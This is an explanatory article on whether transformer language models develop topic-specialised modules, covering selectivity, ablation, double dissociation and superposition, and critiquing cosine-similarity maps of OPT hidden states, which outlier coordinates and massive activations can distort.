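# Topic-specialised modules in transformers: whether they exist and how to detect them

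## What would count as a topic-specialised module

A topic-specialised module is a set of a language model's parts that serves one class of text and that an engineer could remove or change with little effect on the rest of what the model does. The class, or "domain", might be an academic subject such as biology, a language such as Spanish, a literary style, a kind of reasoning, or computer code. Engineers choose the layout of an ordinary language model and training sets its parameters, but nobody builds in such modules, so researchers have to look for any specialisation that has developed.

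A topic-specialised module would be useful because a part with a single function is easier to interpret, edit or delete than a function spread across the whole network. However, researchers have not agreed on what would count as finding one. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 research post, noted that the field lacks a unified definition of modularity and that different definitions often lead to different results.

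### How a transformer processes text

Most current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, uses 768 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in OPT-125M. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

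A layer does not replace the hidden state; it adds to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the rule as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, Attn is the output of the layer's attention heads, h′_ℓ is the hidden state after that output is added, and MLP is the output of the layer's feed-forward part. The running total is called the residual stream. Every component reads from it and adds its output to it, so the last hidden state equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the components.

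Attention heads move information between tokens. A head compares the hidden state of the current token with those of earlier tokens, gives each earlier token a weight, and brings the weighted mix of their information to the current position. In a line of code that begins with "return", for example, a head might fetch variable names from earlier lines. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each head as learning its own specialised kind of retrieval. OPT-125M has twelve heads in each layer.

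The feed-forward part works on each token separately and contains the neurons. OPT-125M has 3,072 per layer, or 36,864 in all. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the hidden state by its own input weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, which in OPT turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then scales a fixed output vector by the result, called its activation, and adds it to the residual stream. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters. This is probably one reason so much of the search for modules has concentrated on them.

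Training repeats one step an enormous number of times. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the correct token more likely.

### Where a module could sit

Whole layers are the coarsest candidates, and unlikely ones, since every token of every text passes through every layer. Attention heads are smaller candidates. Researchers have studied neurons most, partly for convenience and partly because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives training some incentive to align a meaningful quantity with a single neuron. This reasoning does not apply to the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could transform all the coordinates of such a space, reverse the transformation in the weights that read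 from it, and get an identical model whose coordinates mean something else.

Neurons may still be the wrong unit for defining a module. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) define a module as a set of weights that performs a target function. They compare neurons to wires because two functions can send signals through the same neuron while using different weights.

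A module could also occupy a subspace, a set of directions in activation space. Suppose that one neuron's activation equals a code signal plus a prose signal, and another's equals the code signal minus the prose signal. Both neurons respond to both kinds of text, but half the sum of their activations recovers the code signal exactly, and half the difference recovers the prose signal. A search over directions therefore finds a perfect split that a neuron-by-neuron search misses. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) bases three levels of modularity on this distinction.

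A module does not have to be a spatially contiguous region in any of these cases, because the neurons in a layer have no positions and their numbering is arbitrary.

### Four claims about code and prose

If a model handles both computer code and English prose, the claim that it "has a code module" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often treated as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that code is decodable. A researcher collects hidden states from code files and news articles, trains a simple classifier on them, and checks whether it can tell new examples apart. It almost certainly can, because brackets and semicolons already distinguish code in the input to the first layer. The classifier can also succeed without any specialised neurons. If each of 3,072 neurons were more active on code by a tenth of its standard deviation, and their fluctuations were independent,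 no single neuron would stand out, but their summed activity would differ between code and prose by about 5.5 of the sum's standard deviations. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reports a real case of this kind with academic subjects. A classifier could identify the subject more than 85% of the time, although none of 939,008 neurons in three models had over 60% of its activity on any one of four subject groups.

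A stronger claim is that some neurons prefer code. The usual measure is selectivity, which says how much more strongly a neuron responds to one domain than to others. Armstrong and colleagues compute it as a share:

share of neuron n for domain d = M(d, n) / [sum of M(d′, n) over all domains d′]

where M(d, n) is the average size of the neuron's activation on texts from domain d. A neuron that averages 0.9 on code and 0.3 on prose has a code share of 0.75. Without any preference the share would be 0.5, or 0.25 in a comparison of four domains, so a share means little until one knows how many domains went into it. And preference does not establish need. A neuron may fire on every closing bracket while its output vector hardly moves the model's predictions, or while a dozen other neurons contribute the same thing. Armstrong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Le and Li in which neurons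 that a popular method had picked for their activity in one language turned out to have almost no language-specific effect when the experimenters intervened on them.

To show that some parts of a model are necessary for code, a researcher has to ablate them, which means replacing their activations with zero, with their average, or with their values from another input, and then measure how much worse the model performs. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, a review of the same problem in brains, distinguishes necessity from functional specificity. Parts are necessary for code if ablating them harms performance on code, and specific to code if performance on prose and everything else also survives. The lookup table for tokens is necessary for code and for all other text, so it is not a code module. Neurons can also be only partly specific. When Armstrong and colleagues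 ablated code-selective neurons, accuracy on mathematical word problems in English fell by 16 to 24 percentage points more than when random neurons were ablated. A damage matrix shows this spillover. It has one row for each domain's ablated parts and one column for each domain tested, so modules would appear as large numbers on the diagonal with small ones everywhere else.

Even if removing a set of parts damages only the model's code, those parts may not be sufficient for writing code. For example, the removed neurons might track how deeply brackets nest. Without them, the model would write broken code but nearly normal prose. With only those neurons, it could write nothing, because code also depends on heads that fetch variable names and on the English in comments and function names. To test sufficiency, researchers can delete everything outside the proposed module and check whether the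 model can still write code but not prose. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* proposes a version in which the stripped model would continue a passage of Shakespeare as code. Csordás and colleagues run both tests by keeping only the weights that one task requires, expecting the other task to fail, and then keeping only the remaining weights, expecting the reverse.

If a network had two redundant copies of the components it uses to process code, it could lose either one without harm. Each copy would be sufficient but not necessary, so an ablation that changes nothing is poor evidence that no module exists.

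### Double dissociation

A single ablation that harms code much more than prose is weaker evidence of a code module than it seems. Code may be more fragile than prose, since one wrong bracket ruins a program but a paragraph can survive a clumsy word. In that case, removing almost any neurons would harm code more than prose.

Neuropsychologists faced this difficulty when studying brain damage. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described patients who could understand speech but not produce it, and Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but in a jumbled way and could not understand others. The two groups had damage in different parts of the brain. In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern a double dissociation. In a double dissociation, removing part A harms function A and spares function B, while removing part B does the reverse. One function being more fragile than the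 other cannot explain both results. Saha and colleagues call double dissociation the gold standard for modularity in neuroscience, and describe selectivity as the proxy researchers mostly use instead.

Double dissociation has been criticised as a standard for identifying modules. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut damaged an artificial network that read words aloud. Lesions to one pathway mostly impaired abstract words and lesions to another mostly impaired concrete ones, but random damage within a single pathway could produce either pattern. Someone who picked two striking cases from enough damaged networks could therefore find a double dissociation without two modules. Clinical researchers are limited to the patients they have, but transformer researchers can choose neurons by a fixed rule before testing, repeat the lesion across models, and ablate random sets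 of the same size. The random sets provide a null baseline, the score that a method gives when there is no modular structure to find.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

Many neurons would be hard to group into a topic-specialised module because they respond to unrelated kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and their leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this is Python", that the network represents as a direction in activation space.

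A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions are allowed to overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at cos 72°, about 0.31, along each neighbouring direction. This interference does little harm because two rare features seldom occur together. However, inspecting one coordinate at a time doesn't isolate a feature,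 since each coordinate responds to at least four of the five.

Ablating a neuron that carries part of a Python feature and part of a date feature will hurt both. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with neurons to spare. Saha and colleagues distinguish superposition, which concerns how features share space, from modularity, which concerns whether one computation can fail while another survives. The pair of neurons that mixed a code signal with a prose signal shows how signals can be cleanly separable even when individual neurons mix them.

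### Topics and processing steps

Separate modules for code and prose would be divided by topic. A module could instead handle a processing step that texts on every topic need, such as getting the grammar right, copying a name from earlier in the passage, or drawing a conclusion. Barez and colleagues include in their list of known circuits (sets of connected components that jointly produce some behaviour) a pair of attention heads that work together to help a model learn from examples in its prompt. Such a pair can be equally useful for code and fiction.

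*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) studies processing steps rather than topics. Ablating the neurons needed for language tasks introduced grammatical errors but left the models' reasoning largely intact. Ablating the neurons needed for physical reasoning led the models to write well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. A network could have modules like these without having any for subjects such as biology or law.

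A comparison between domains can accidentally find neurons that perform a processing step rather than specialise in a topic. The code-selective neurons that mattered for word problems, for example, may handle some stepwise manipulation of symbols that programs and arithmetic share. "Code-selective" would then describe the texts used to find them better than it describes their function. The comparison can also pick up surface features, because code differs from prose in punctuation, layout and vocabulary as well as in subject. A neuron that counted the spaces at the start of a line would look specialised for code. Texts that separate these differences, such as an essay about programming or an algorithm in plain English, allow a fairer test.

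### Reasons to expect modules, and to doubt them

Researchers usually look for modules in neural networks because living things are full of them. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* started from the hypothesis that large networks might become modular by default, as organisms seem to have done. A more specific reason to expect modules is that they prevent interference between tasks. Csordás and colleagues point out that if separate weights serve separate functions, further training on one function cannot damage the other. Saha and colleagues observe that dedicated neurons also reduce the wiring a brain needs, but this advantage means little in a network whose neurons have no location.

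Training does not reward separation, because it scores a network only on how well it predicts the next token. A tangled network that predicts as well as a modular one gets the same score. Csordás and colleagues suggest that standard networks have no bias towards separating two jobs that a modular design would keep apart: transforming data and routing it to the right place.

Any separation between modules may come from differences in the training texts. A question about cellular respiration and one about differential equations share English grammar and much academic vocabulary, so training on either adjusts largely the same weights. Chinese, English and code have far fewer tokens in common. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from three already trained models that modules should form for languages and for code but not for school subjects. They did not train a model on a different mixture of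 text to see whether its modules would change.

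## Comparing hidden states across texts and layers

One way to look for topic-specialised modules is to run texts from several domains through a model and compare the hidden states they produce. If hidden states were similar among biology texts and among law texts, but differed between the two subjects, different parts of the network might be processing each subject. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* tried this on two of Meta's OPT models. The project was small and exploratory, and later studies have used far more text, but it is still a useful starting point because commenters spelled out the assumptions needed to infer modules from similar hidden states.

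The work began with the idea that a language model predicts text by inferring from the context what sort of mind is writing, then simulating that mind. If so, the model might use different parts of its network to continue a news article than to continue a program.

### Building a similarity map

The author chose four articles from the news site Vox, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code, and admits to picking them "on a whim". Two pieces of code came from the Linux kernel and one from Angular, a library for building web pages. The author cut each text to 512 tokens, ran it through the model and saved the hidden states at every layer.

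Comparing only the last token of each text would be risky, because two unrelated texts can happen to have the same word there. The author therefore took ten tokens per text, at every fourth position from 475 to 511. With ten texts, this gives 100 vectors per layer, and each layer's similarity map is a 100-by-100 grid with a score for every pair. Sampling several tokens per text also shows how similar two tokens from the same text are, which gives a baseline for comparisons between texts.

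The score is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |a| is the length of vector a. A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The maps show negative scores as zero. If texts resemble only others in their own category, the map has bright squares along its diagonal.

The author drew two kinds of map. One compared the output of each layer's attention heads before the model added it to the residual stream. The other compared the hidden states after the whole layer. Those hidden states include everything earlier layers added, so their maps change slowly from layer to layer. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026), for example, successive hidden states from layer 23 to layer 28 had similarities above 95%. A pattern that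 persists through several hidden-state maps is therefore closer to one observation than to several independent ones.

OPT-2.7B has 32 layers. The post says its vectors have 2,048 numbers, but *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the models, lists 2,560. The model with 1.3 billion parameters does have vectors of 2,048 numbers, but it has only 24 layers. Since the post's maps cover 32 layers, the author almost certainly used OPT-2.7B and misstated its width, an error that does not affect the similarity scores.

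### What the maps showed

In the first layer of OPT-125M, the attention outputs of most tokens were very similar. They grew less alike over the following layers until most had little similarity. Towards the end, outputs from the machine-learning papers resembled one another, as did those from the Linux code. In the last layer all outputs became more similar again, but those from the same text or category were still noticeably more alike. The hidden states changed more gradually. Their similarity between categories started fairly high and fell, while their similarity within categories rose unevenly.

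OPT-2.7B showed much the same pattern. In its attention outputs, same-category blocks appeared within the first few layers and then disappeared, so that in the middle of the network even tokens from the same text hardly resembled each other. Tokens then became similar again, first within each text, then within each category, and finally across almost all the texts.

The Vox articles, which share a house style but cover different subjects, did not form a block. This suggests that a shared house style was not enough to produce one, and the author concluded that similarity seemed to follow knowledge more than style. However, the machine-learning papers that did form a block share a subject, a vocabulary and an academic style, and any of these could have produced it. The author also conceded that simple mechanisms might explain the patterns, such as attention heads that find an earlier occurrence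 of a phrase and copy what followed it.

Some of the layer-by-layer pattern probably has nothing to do with topics. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) mapped the similarities between the attention outputs for the tokens of a single 128-token text. Similarity was spread over the whole map in layer 1, concentrated along the diagonal in layer 6, and extended over tokens in the same sentence in layer 11. This resembles the sequence in OPT, although the experiment did not compare topics.

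The way overall similarity changes across layers also varies between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found that their average similarity barely changed across layers, staying at about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and at about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A score of 0.6 between two biology texts would therefore be well above average in the Llama model but below average in the Pythia model.

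### Single coordinates and vector lengths

The author also plotted individual coordinates of the hidden state across the layers, with one line per sampled token, coloured by category. In OPT-125M, coordinates 6, 15 and 45 showed faint groupings, while 1, 16 and 20 looked random. In OPT-2.7B, coordinate 13 clearly separated the lines for different texts, which the author found very promising. Coordinates 69 and 256 were more typical, with at most a weak pattern.

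With only ten texts, one coordinate that separates the topics is weak evidence. A coordinate that gave each text a random value would still sort the ten texts into three unbroken topic groups about once in 700 tries, so three or four of the 2,560 coordinates at any given layer would do so by chance. The author examined only a few coordinates, so coordinate 13's grouping may not be due to chance, but checking this would require new texts. The author also acknowledged that directions combining several coordinates might be better to study.

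Cosine similarity has another weakness, which the author pointed out: it ignores length. An attention output that hardly changes the residual stream counts as much as one that dominates it. The author's remedy was a "scaled cosine similarity", which divides every vector by the length of the longest one instead of by its own:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / L²

where L is the length of the longest vector. This has a drawback too. A vector one-tenth as long as the longest scores only 0.01 even with itself, so two outputs that are both close to nothing look dissimilar. The scaled maps, which the author added in an appendix, showed much the same patterns and made it easier to see that some texts produced larger outputs than others.

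### The search for a narrow passage

An earlier method, tried before the maps were made, was meant to find modules without comparing topics. A module might compute a lot internally but pass only a short summary to the rest of the network. If so, the vectors somewhere in the model should carry information in fewer dimensions than they have.

The author looked for such a passage by computing a Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into independent directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly a change in that direction affects the output. The number of singular values above zero is the width of the passage.

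The method cannot work on the whole model at once, because the residual stream carries the input straight to the output and so no passage looks narrow. The tests therefore covered the attention and feed-forward parts separately, without the residual stream. Attention showed no clear narrowing. The feed-forward part in the first layer of OPT-125M let through about 1,240 of a possible 1,536 directions for a two-token input, and about 9,200 of 26,112 for a 34-token input.

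These counts are probably weak evidence about modules. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, so the counts work out to about 620 and 270 directions per token. An OPT neuron outputs zero when its input sum is negative, and a small change in its input doesn't alter that. If only 270 neurons are active on a token, changes in at most 270 directions can get through. The narrowing may therefore reflect how many neurons are active on each token, even if no summary passes between modules.

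A commenter cautioned that software usually computes singular values only to within about a hundred-millionth of the largest one, so the long flat tails near the bottom of the graphs were almost certainly zeros with rounding error. Longer inputs weren't feasible because the author estimated that the table for 768 tokens would take up 1.4 terabytes.

### From similar hidden states to separate components

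The study's ultimate goal was the sufficiency test, in which a stripped-down model continues Shakespeare as code. This is more demanding than finding blocks in a map. The study identified a loophole in the test: someone could force the model to output only code by altering just the final step, which turns the last hidden state into token probabilities, while the rest of the network still processed Shakespeare as Shakespeare. The study did not attempt the test, and it reported no strong evidence for or against modularity.

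In the comments, Lucius Bushnaq asked whether he had understood how the similarity maps were supposed to bear on modules. He reconstructed the argument roughly as follows:

1. Texts on the same topic produce similar hidden states at every layer, and texts on different topics end up in different parts of the space.
2. Each layer acts only on certain subspaces of the residual stream and writes its results back into the stream.
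3. If different topics occupy different subspaces, different attention heads and feed-forward layers must be dealing with them.
4. Different parts of the network are therefore active for different topics.

The author replied that this was the main idea. But the maps support only its first step, and different directions are not the same as separate subspaces. Suppose a biology text gives the hidden state (1, 0) and a law text gives (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is zero, but a neuron with input weights (1, 1) has an activation of 1 on both. Similar hidden states can also activate different neurons. If biology gives (10, 1) and law gives (10, −1), the cosine similarity is 0.98. Yet in a network like OPT, a neuron with input weights (0, 1) fires only on biology, and one with weights (0, −1) fires only on law. We therefore can't tell from a similarity map which neurons are active on each text.

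Bushnaq proposed the more direct method of recording which attention heads and feed-forward layers have notably high or low activations on each topic, much as a brain scanner shows which regions react to sights or sounds. He added that this would not find modules that handle different steps in processing the same text.

The author had already looked at attention heads in OPT-125M and had not found them any better at distinguishing categories. Heads in the same layer produced outputs of similar size, and differences between texts came mainly from one unusually large coordinate in a head's output rather than from whole heads switching on for a category. This is some evidence against topic-specialised heads in a small model, but it doesn't show whether neurons specialise. The author later tested that by removing neurons.

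### Academic subjects in larger samples

The blocks in the OPT maps came from only ten texts, so they could be an accident of which texts were chosen. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran about 111,000 abstracts of scientific papers through eleven models and collected the last token's hidden state at every layer. The abstracts came from six fields: computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they looked for a flat boundary that completely separated the hidden states of one field's abstracts from those of the other's. The table gives the results at each model's best layer.

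| Model | Numbers per hidden state | Pairs fully separated, of 15 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0 | 96.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 0 | 97.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 5 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 8 | 98.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 13 | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 14 | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 14 | 99.8% |
| GPT-J | 4,096 | 14 | 99.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 14 | 99.8% |
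| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 15 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 5,120 | 15 | 100% |

An abstract's academic field is clearly decodable from hidden states, even in GPT-2. But separation improves almost in step with the width of the hidden state, and some of that improvement must be geometric, since a wider space offers more possible boundaries. Saglam and colleagues left out economics and quantitative finance because each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts, and almost any labelling is separable when there are fewer points than dimensions. A classifier trained on the ten OPT texts would have succeeded for the same reason. With up to 40,000 abstracts per pair, chance cannot explain the results for the large models, but it is hard to say how much of their advantage over GPT-2 comes from representing the fields better.

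Separation also became stronger towards the last layers. Width cannot explain this, because it stays the same throughout a model.

The boundaries depend on more than technical terms. Saglam and colleagues masked rare words in the abstracts, then progressively more common ones. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a masking threshold of 10%, but most other pairs stayed separable until 50 or 60%. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) computed a direction for each topic separately in each language. In four large models, the directions for the same topic had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 across languages, which shared vocabulary could hardly explain.

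Even when a text changes subject abruptly, the similarity between whole hidden states may barely show it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran an experiment much like the OPT one, joining passages from four subjects into one sequence and comparing the hidden states of its tokens. The passages came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The average similarity was 0.17 between tokens from the same subject and 0.14 between tokens from different subjects.

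The results changed when the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks each hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their version allowed features to persist from token to token. Similarity computed from the slowest-changing features was positive between tokens on the same subject and negative between tokens on different subjects. Some of the similarity within a passage is built in, since a feature that persists makes neighbouring tokens alike. The shift at each boundary between subjects is more informative, because the training used no subject labels. It suggests that topic occupies a small part of the hidden state and so has little effect on a similarity score for the whole vector.

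Researchers disagree about where in the network subjects separate best. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) found the clearest clusters by MMLU subject in the early layers, especially when the prompt contained five worked examples. MMLU's worked examples usually come from the same subject as the question, which gives the model more text to identify the subject by. The clustering and classifier results may still be compatible, because a clustering algorithm looks for dense groups, whereas a classifier needs only a boundary. Hidden states could stop clustering by subject in later layers while remaining separable.

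*Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reduces the hidden state at each layer to a single number, the standard deviation of its coordinates, and plots how that number changes with depth. In four models of up to seven billion parameters, questions about mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities produced different curves. In Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the wording of the prompt affected the curves until about layer 16 and mattered little afterwards. The paper cautions that a curve may reflect a mixture of narrower subjects and might not carry over to other questions with the same label. The measure is even weaker evidence of modules than cosine similarity, because two hidden states can have the same standard deviation even if they share no active coordinates.

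They also trained a classifier to read the domain from Phi-3-mini's hidden states and send each question to a suitable version of the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 40% with the version tuned for mathematics to 56% with the classifier. The gain must have come from problems that the classifier sent to other versions, because it would have scored the same 40% if it had recognised every problem as mathematics. The gain therefore does not seem to be strong evidence that the hidden states identify the domain.

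### Style

Testing whether hidden states reflect style as well as subject requires texts in which the two vary independently, which the Vox articles and machine-learning papers did not provide. In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) started with two literary works that nearly do. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells the story of one bus journey in many styles, while Félix Fénéon's three-line news items report many events in one style. The researchers took 73 texts from each and had GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's in Queneau's various styles. This gave them all four combinations of fixed or varied topic and fixed or varied style, with 292 texts in French and 292 in English.

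They then tested twelve embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the vectors into four groups. For one of Mistral's models, with the vectors reduced to two dimensions, the groups matched the four combinations with a score of 0.85 in French and 0.75 in English, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the other models did worse, and the lowest French score was 0.39. Style can therefore noticeably affect these vectors, but half of the combinations contain only text by GPT-4o, so the algorithm may partly have separated human writing from machine writing. The experiment also used only each model's final vector.

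Studies that do compare layers tend to find a stronger signal of style in the later ones. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) trained classifiers to tell a person's own writing from a model's neutral answer to the same request. Their AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random genuine text above a random generated one, exceeded 0.85 at every layer and rose with depth. Here too, the classifiers could have learned to recognise machine-written text rather than the individual's style.

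*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) looked for literary style in single neurons and found little difference before layer 16. In layers 16 to 23, 27,122 of 32,768 neurons showed a statistically significant response to style, but the average difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the largest was 1.4 standard deviations. Weak differences across this many neurons would make style easy for a classifier to read even if no group of neurons specialised in it.

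Superficial features such as length can also be mistaken for style. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) checked for this by having a model answer a prompt 30 times and looking for the main directions in which the answers varied. In the second-to-last layer of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, these directions corresponded to qualities such as formality and sarcasm. Vectors from a separate text encoder mostly showed differences in length and vocabulary instead. This comparison makes it less likely that the directions in Qwen reflect only superficial features, although it changes both the model and the kind of vector.

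### Kinds of text and kinds of processing

Even perfect separation between hidden states may not indicate separate modules. Saglam and colleagues gave chat models the same questions with and without a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. Adding this 15-token sentence separated the hidden states more consistently than changing the academic field did. The same components probably process both versions of a question, and the added sentence gives them extra information about what to write next.

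*On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem with texts that differ much more from each other. Hidden states for simple language and for equations were perfectly separable. Mathematical word problems, which require both language and arithmetic, formed their own cluster throughout the layers. Their hidden states did not move between the two regions as the model read the problem and calculated, as one might expect if the regions belonged to two modules. A classifier trained on the simpler examples labelled the word problems as language at every layer. The clusters apparently reflected how the text looked more than what the model had to do with it.

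In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, the same researchers (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) then extracted the circuits that five models use for linguistic and arithmetic tasks, measured their overlap and tested their causal effects. The overlap between two circuits depended mostly on whether the tasks were linguistic or arithmetic, and much less on shared vocabulary or similar syntax. This is better evidence of separate components than any cluster of hidden states, because circuits are the parts of the model that carry out the task. However, it supports a division between abilities and leaves open whether a model also uses different components for different topics, such as biology and law.

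## Why similarity scores can mislead about modules

The biology and law examples showed that texts with very different hidden states can activate the same neurons, and that texts with almost identical hidden states can activate different ones. A similarity map is therefore uncertain evidence about modules even without distorted scores. The scores can also be distorted, because a few coordinates, tokens or texts can determine most of the pattern in a map.

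### Similar hidden states and shared neurons

The two cases undermine different steps of the argument that Lucius Bushnaq reconstructed from the OPT maps. The third step infers separate components from separate subspaces. It fails when hidden states at right angles activate the same neuron, because the topics occupy separate subspaces but the neuron reads from both.

Two topics can activate different neurons even when their hidden states are nearly parallel. The topics then look almost the same on a similarity map, so a map without blocks doesn't rule out modules.

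How well the similarity of two hidden states predicts the number of active neurons they share depends on the weights. If the weights were random, a neuron that fires on one of two hidden states θ degrees apart would also fire on the other with probability 1 − θ/180. Hidden states at right angles would share half their active neurons, and hidden states with a cosine similarity of 0.92 would share about 87%. However, training makes the weights far from random, and any modules would be a product of that training, so this rule may not hold for them.

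Even neurons that respond to the same inputs may not do the same job. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and kept the 249 that were at least 80% accurate. They grouped the neurons in each hidden layer in eight ways, four based on how similarly two neurons responded to inputs and four on how similarly they affected the network's output or its error. Groupings of the same kind mostly agreed with one another, but the response-based groupings agreed little with the effect-based ones. The same mismatch appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. The result may not carry over to language models, because these networks had only 64 neurons per layer and recognising digits may not require modules.

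### A few very large coordinates

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so a single large coordinate can outweigh all the others. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9999, but it drops to 0 if the first coordinate is removed.

Real models have coordinates like this. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens into the contributions of individual coordinates:

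contribution of coordinate i = u_i v_i / (|u| |v|)

One study tested four early transformers whose internal vectors have 768 coordinates. In GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate supplied 76% of the average similarity and three supplied 97%. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied about 99%.

A large coordinate that has the same value for every token would raise all the scores without changing which pairs look most alike. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the coordinates that contributed most and checked how well the new scores predicted the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the scores without the top three coordinates explained only 23% of the variance in the original scores. In layer 11 of BERT, the scores without the top coordinate explained less than 5%. A map based on the original scores from either layer would mostly reflect a few coordinates.

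The coordinates that dominated similarity were especially sensitive to full stops and to the first position in the text. When Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate of the last layer to zero in turn, the dominant ones in GPT-2 and XLNet had almost no effect on the predicted tokens. So a block in a similarity map could come from coordinates that the model hardly uses at that point.

Larger models have an even more extreme version. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that in Meta's LLaMA2-7B a typical coordinate has a size of about 0.2, while the largest reaches 2,622. These "massive activations" occur in only two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Since nearly all the other coordinates are around 1 or smaller, two tokens that share a value of 2,600 have a cosine similarity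 above 0.99 whatever their texts are about.

Massive activations are useful to the model. Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in the layer where they first appear, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy unchanged, so later layers evidently rely on them as constants. This is compatible with Timkey and van Schijndel's result, because they intervened in the last layers of different models, where massive activations have usually begun to shrink. Even if a model needs a constant, that constant doesn't help us compare topics, because it is the same for all of them.

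Massive activations are also easy to confuse with outlier features, which are coordinates with fairly large values on many tokens. Sun and colleagues found ten outlier features in LLaMA2-7B, and none of them matched the two coordinates with massive activations, so anyone cleaning up a similarity map has to look for both outlier features and massive activations.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations as pervasive and traces them to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward layer. The layer produces them when that coordinate passes a certain value. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that some activations in Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format. The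 software then recorded them as infinite, which would make a cosine similarity impossible to compute.

### A narrow cone

If hidden states pointed in random directions, two unrelated tokens would have an average similarity of about 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found an average of roughly 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, rising to nearly 1 in the last layer. The averages are this high because the hidden states all lie in a narrow cone.

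When hidden states lie in a narrow cone, their cosine similarities fall in a narrow range. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Two texts with identical individual vectors score 1, two with unrelated ones score 0.9, and two with opposite ones score 0.8. On a map coloured from 0 to 1, all pairs would have similar colours.

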